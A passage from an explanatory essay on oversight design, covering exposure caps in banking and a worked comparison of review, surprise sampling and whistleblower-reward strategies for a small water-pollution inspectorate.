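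*Caps* limit how much depends on any one judgment. The panel also encourages combining encryption schemes with different mathematical foundations, so that an attacker has to break both. In banking, international rules generally stop a large bank from lending any one borrower more than a quarter of the bank's core capital. If the bank and its supervisor both misjudge the borrower, the bank can survive the loss. A supervisor can check compliance by adding up the bank's loans to each borrower, though a borrower may disguise its total debt by borrowing through several companies.

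A cap can also put pressure on a party that the overseer does not yet trust. In 2018, after Wells Fargo employees had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond about $1.95 trillion in assets until it improved its controls. The limit lasted until 2025. The Federal Reserve could check the bank's size without the expertise needed to judge its controls, and the cap gave the bank a strong reason to provide convincing evidence that they had improved. The drawback is that a well-run bank under the same limit would have to turn away good customers.

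### A choice for a small inspectorate

Suppose an inspectorate has €600,000 a year to oversee 300 factories that treat their waste water before releasing it into a river. Each review of a factory's written report costs €4,000, so the inspectorate can review 150 a year. A factory that secretly skips treatment on 60% of days saves €100,000 a year and risks a fine of €1 million. Reviewers used to catch 30% of the violators whose reports they read, so the expected fine was €150,000. Now that factories use AI to write consistent reports, reviewers catch only 10%, and the expected fine is €50,000.

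The inspectorate could replace the reviews with surprise visits to take water samples. It could afford 60 visits at €10,000 each. If a factory skips treatment on 60% of days, a visit on a random day has a 60% chance of catching it. Alternatively, the inspectorate could spend €100,000 on staff to handle tips, pay rewards out of the fines, and use the rest of its budget for 125 reviews. If five employees at each factory know about the dumping, and each has a 1% to 2% chance of exposing it, the plans compare as follows.

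| Plan | Chance of catching a violator in a year | Expected fine | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews only | 5% | €50,000 | Already failing |
| Surprise samples | 12% | €120,000 | Samples are clean but the river stays dirty |
| Reviews and rewards | 9% to 13% | €89,000 to €134,000 | Samples reveal violators whom nobody reported |

The inspectorate should choose surprise sampling over rewards for employees who report dumping. Rewards might deter factories slightly more, but only if employees are willing to talk, which the inspectorate cannot know in advance. It is also hard for a factory to beat sampling by dumping less often. A factory that skipped treatment on 30% of days would halve its chance of getting caught, but also its savings. The factory must be able to pay the fine, so the inspectorate should require insurance or a deposit from small factories.

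The plan would fail if factories learned when inspectors were coming. The inspectorate could check for this by comparing its samples with readings from a sensor in the river. If every factory's samples were clean but pollution in the river had not changed, that would suggest that somebody was warning the factories or that the pollution came from elsewhere. A reward programme would be harder to monitor, because a lack of tips could mean either that factories were honest or that employees were afraid to report violations. The inspectorate would need surprise samples to tell which.
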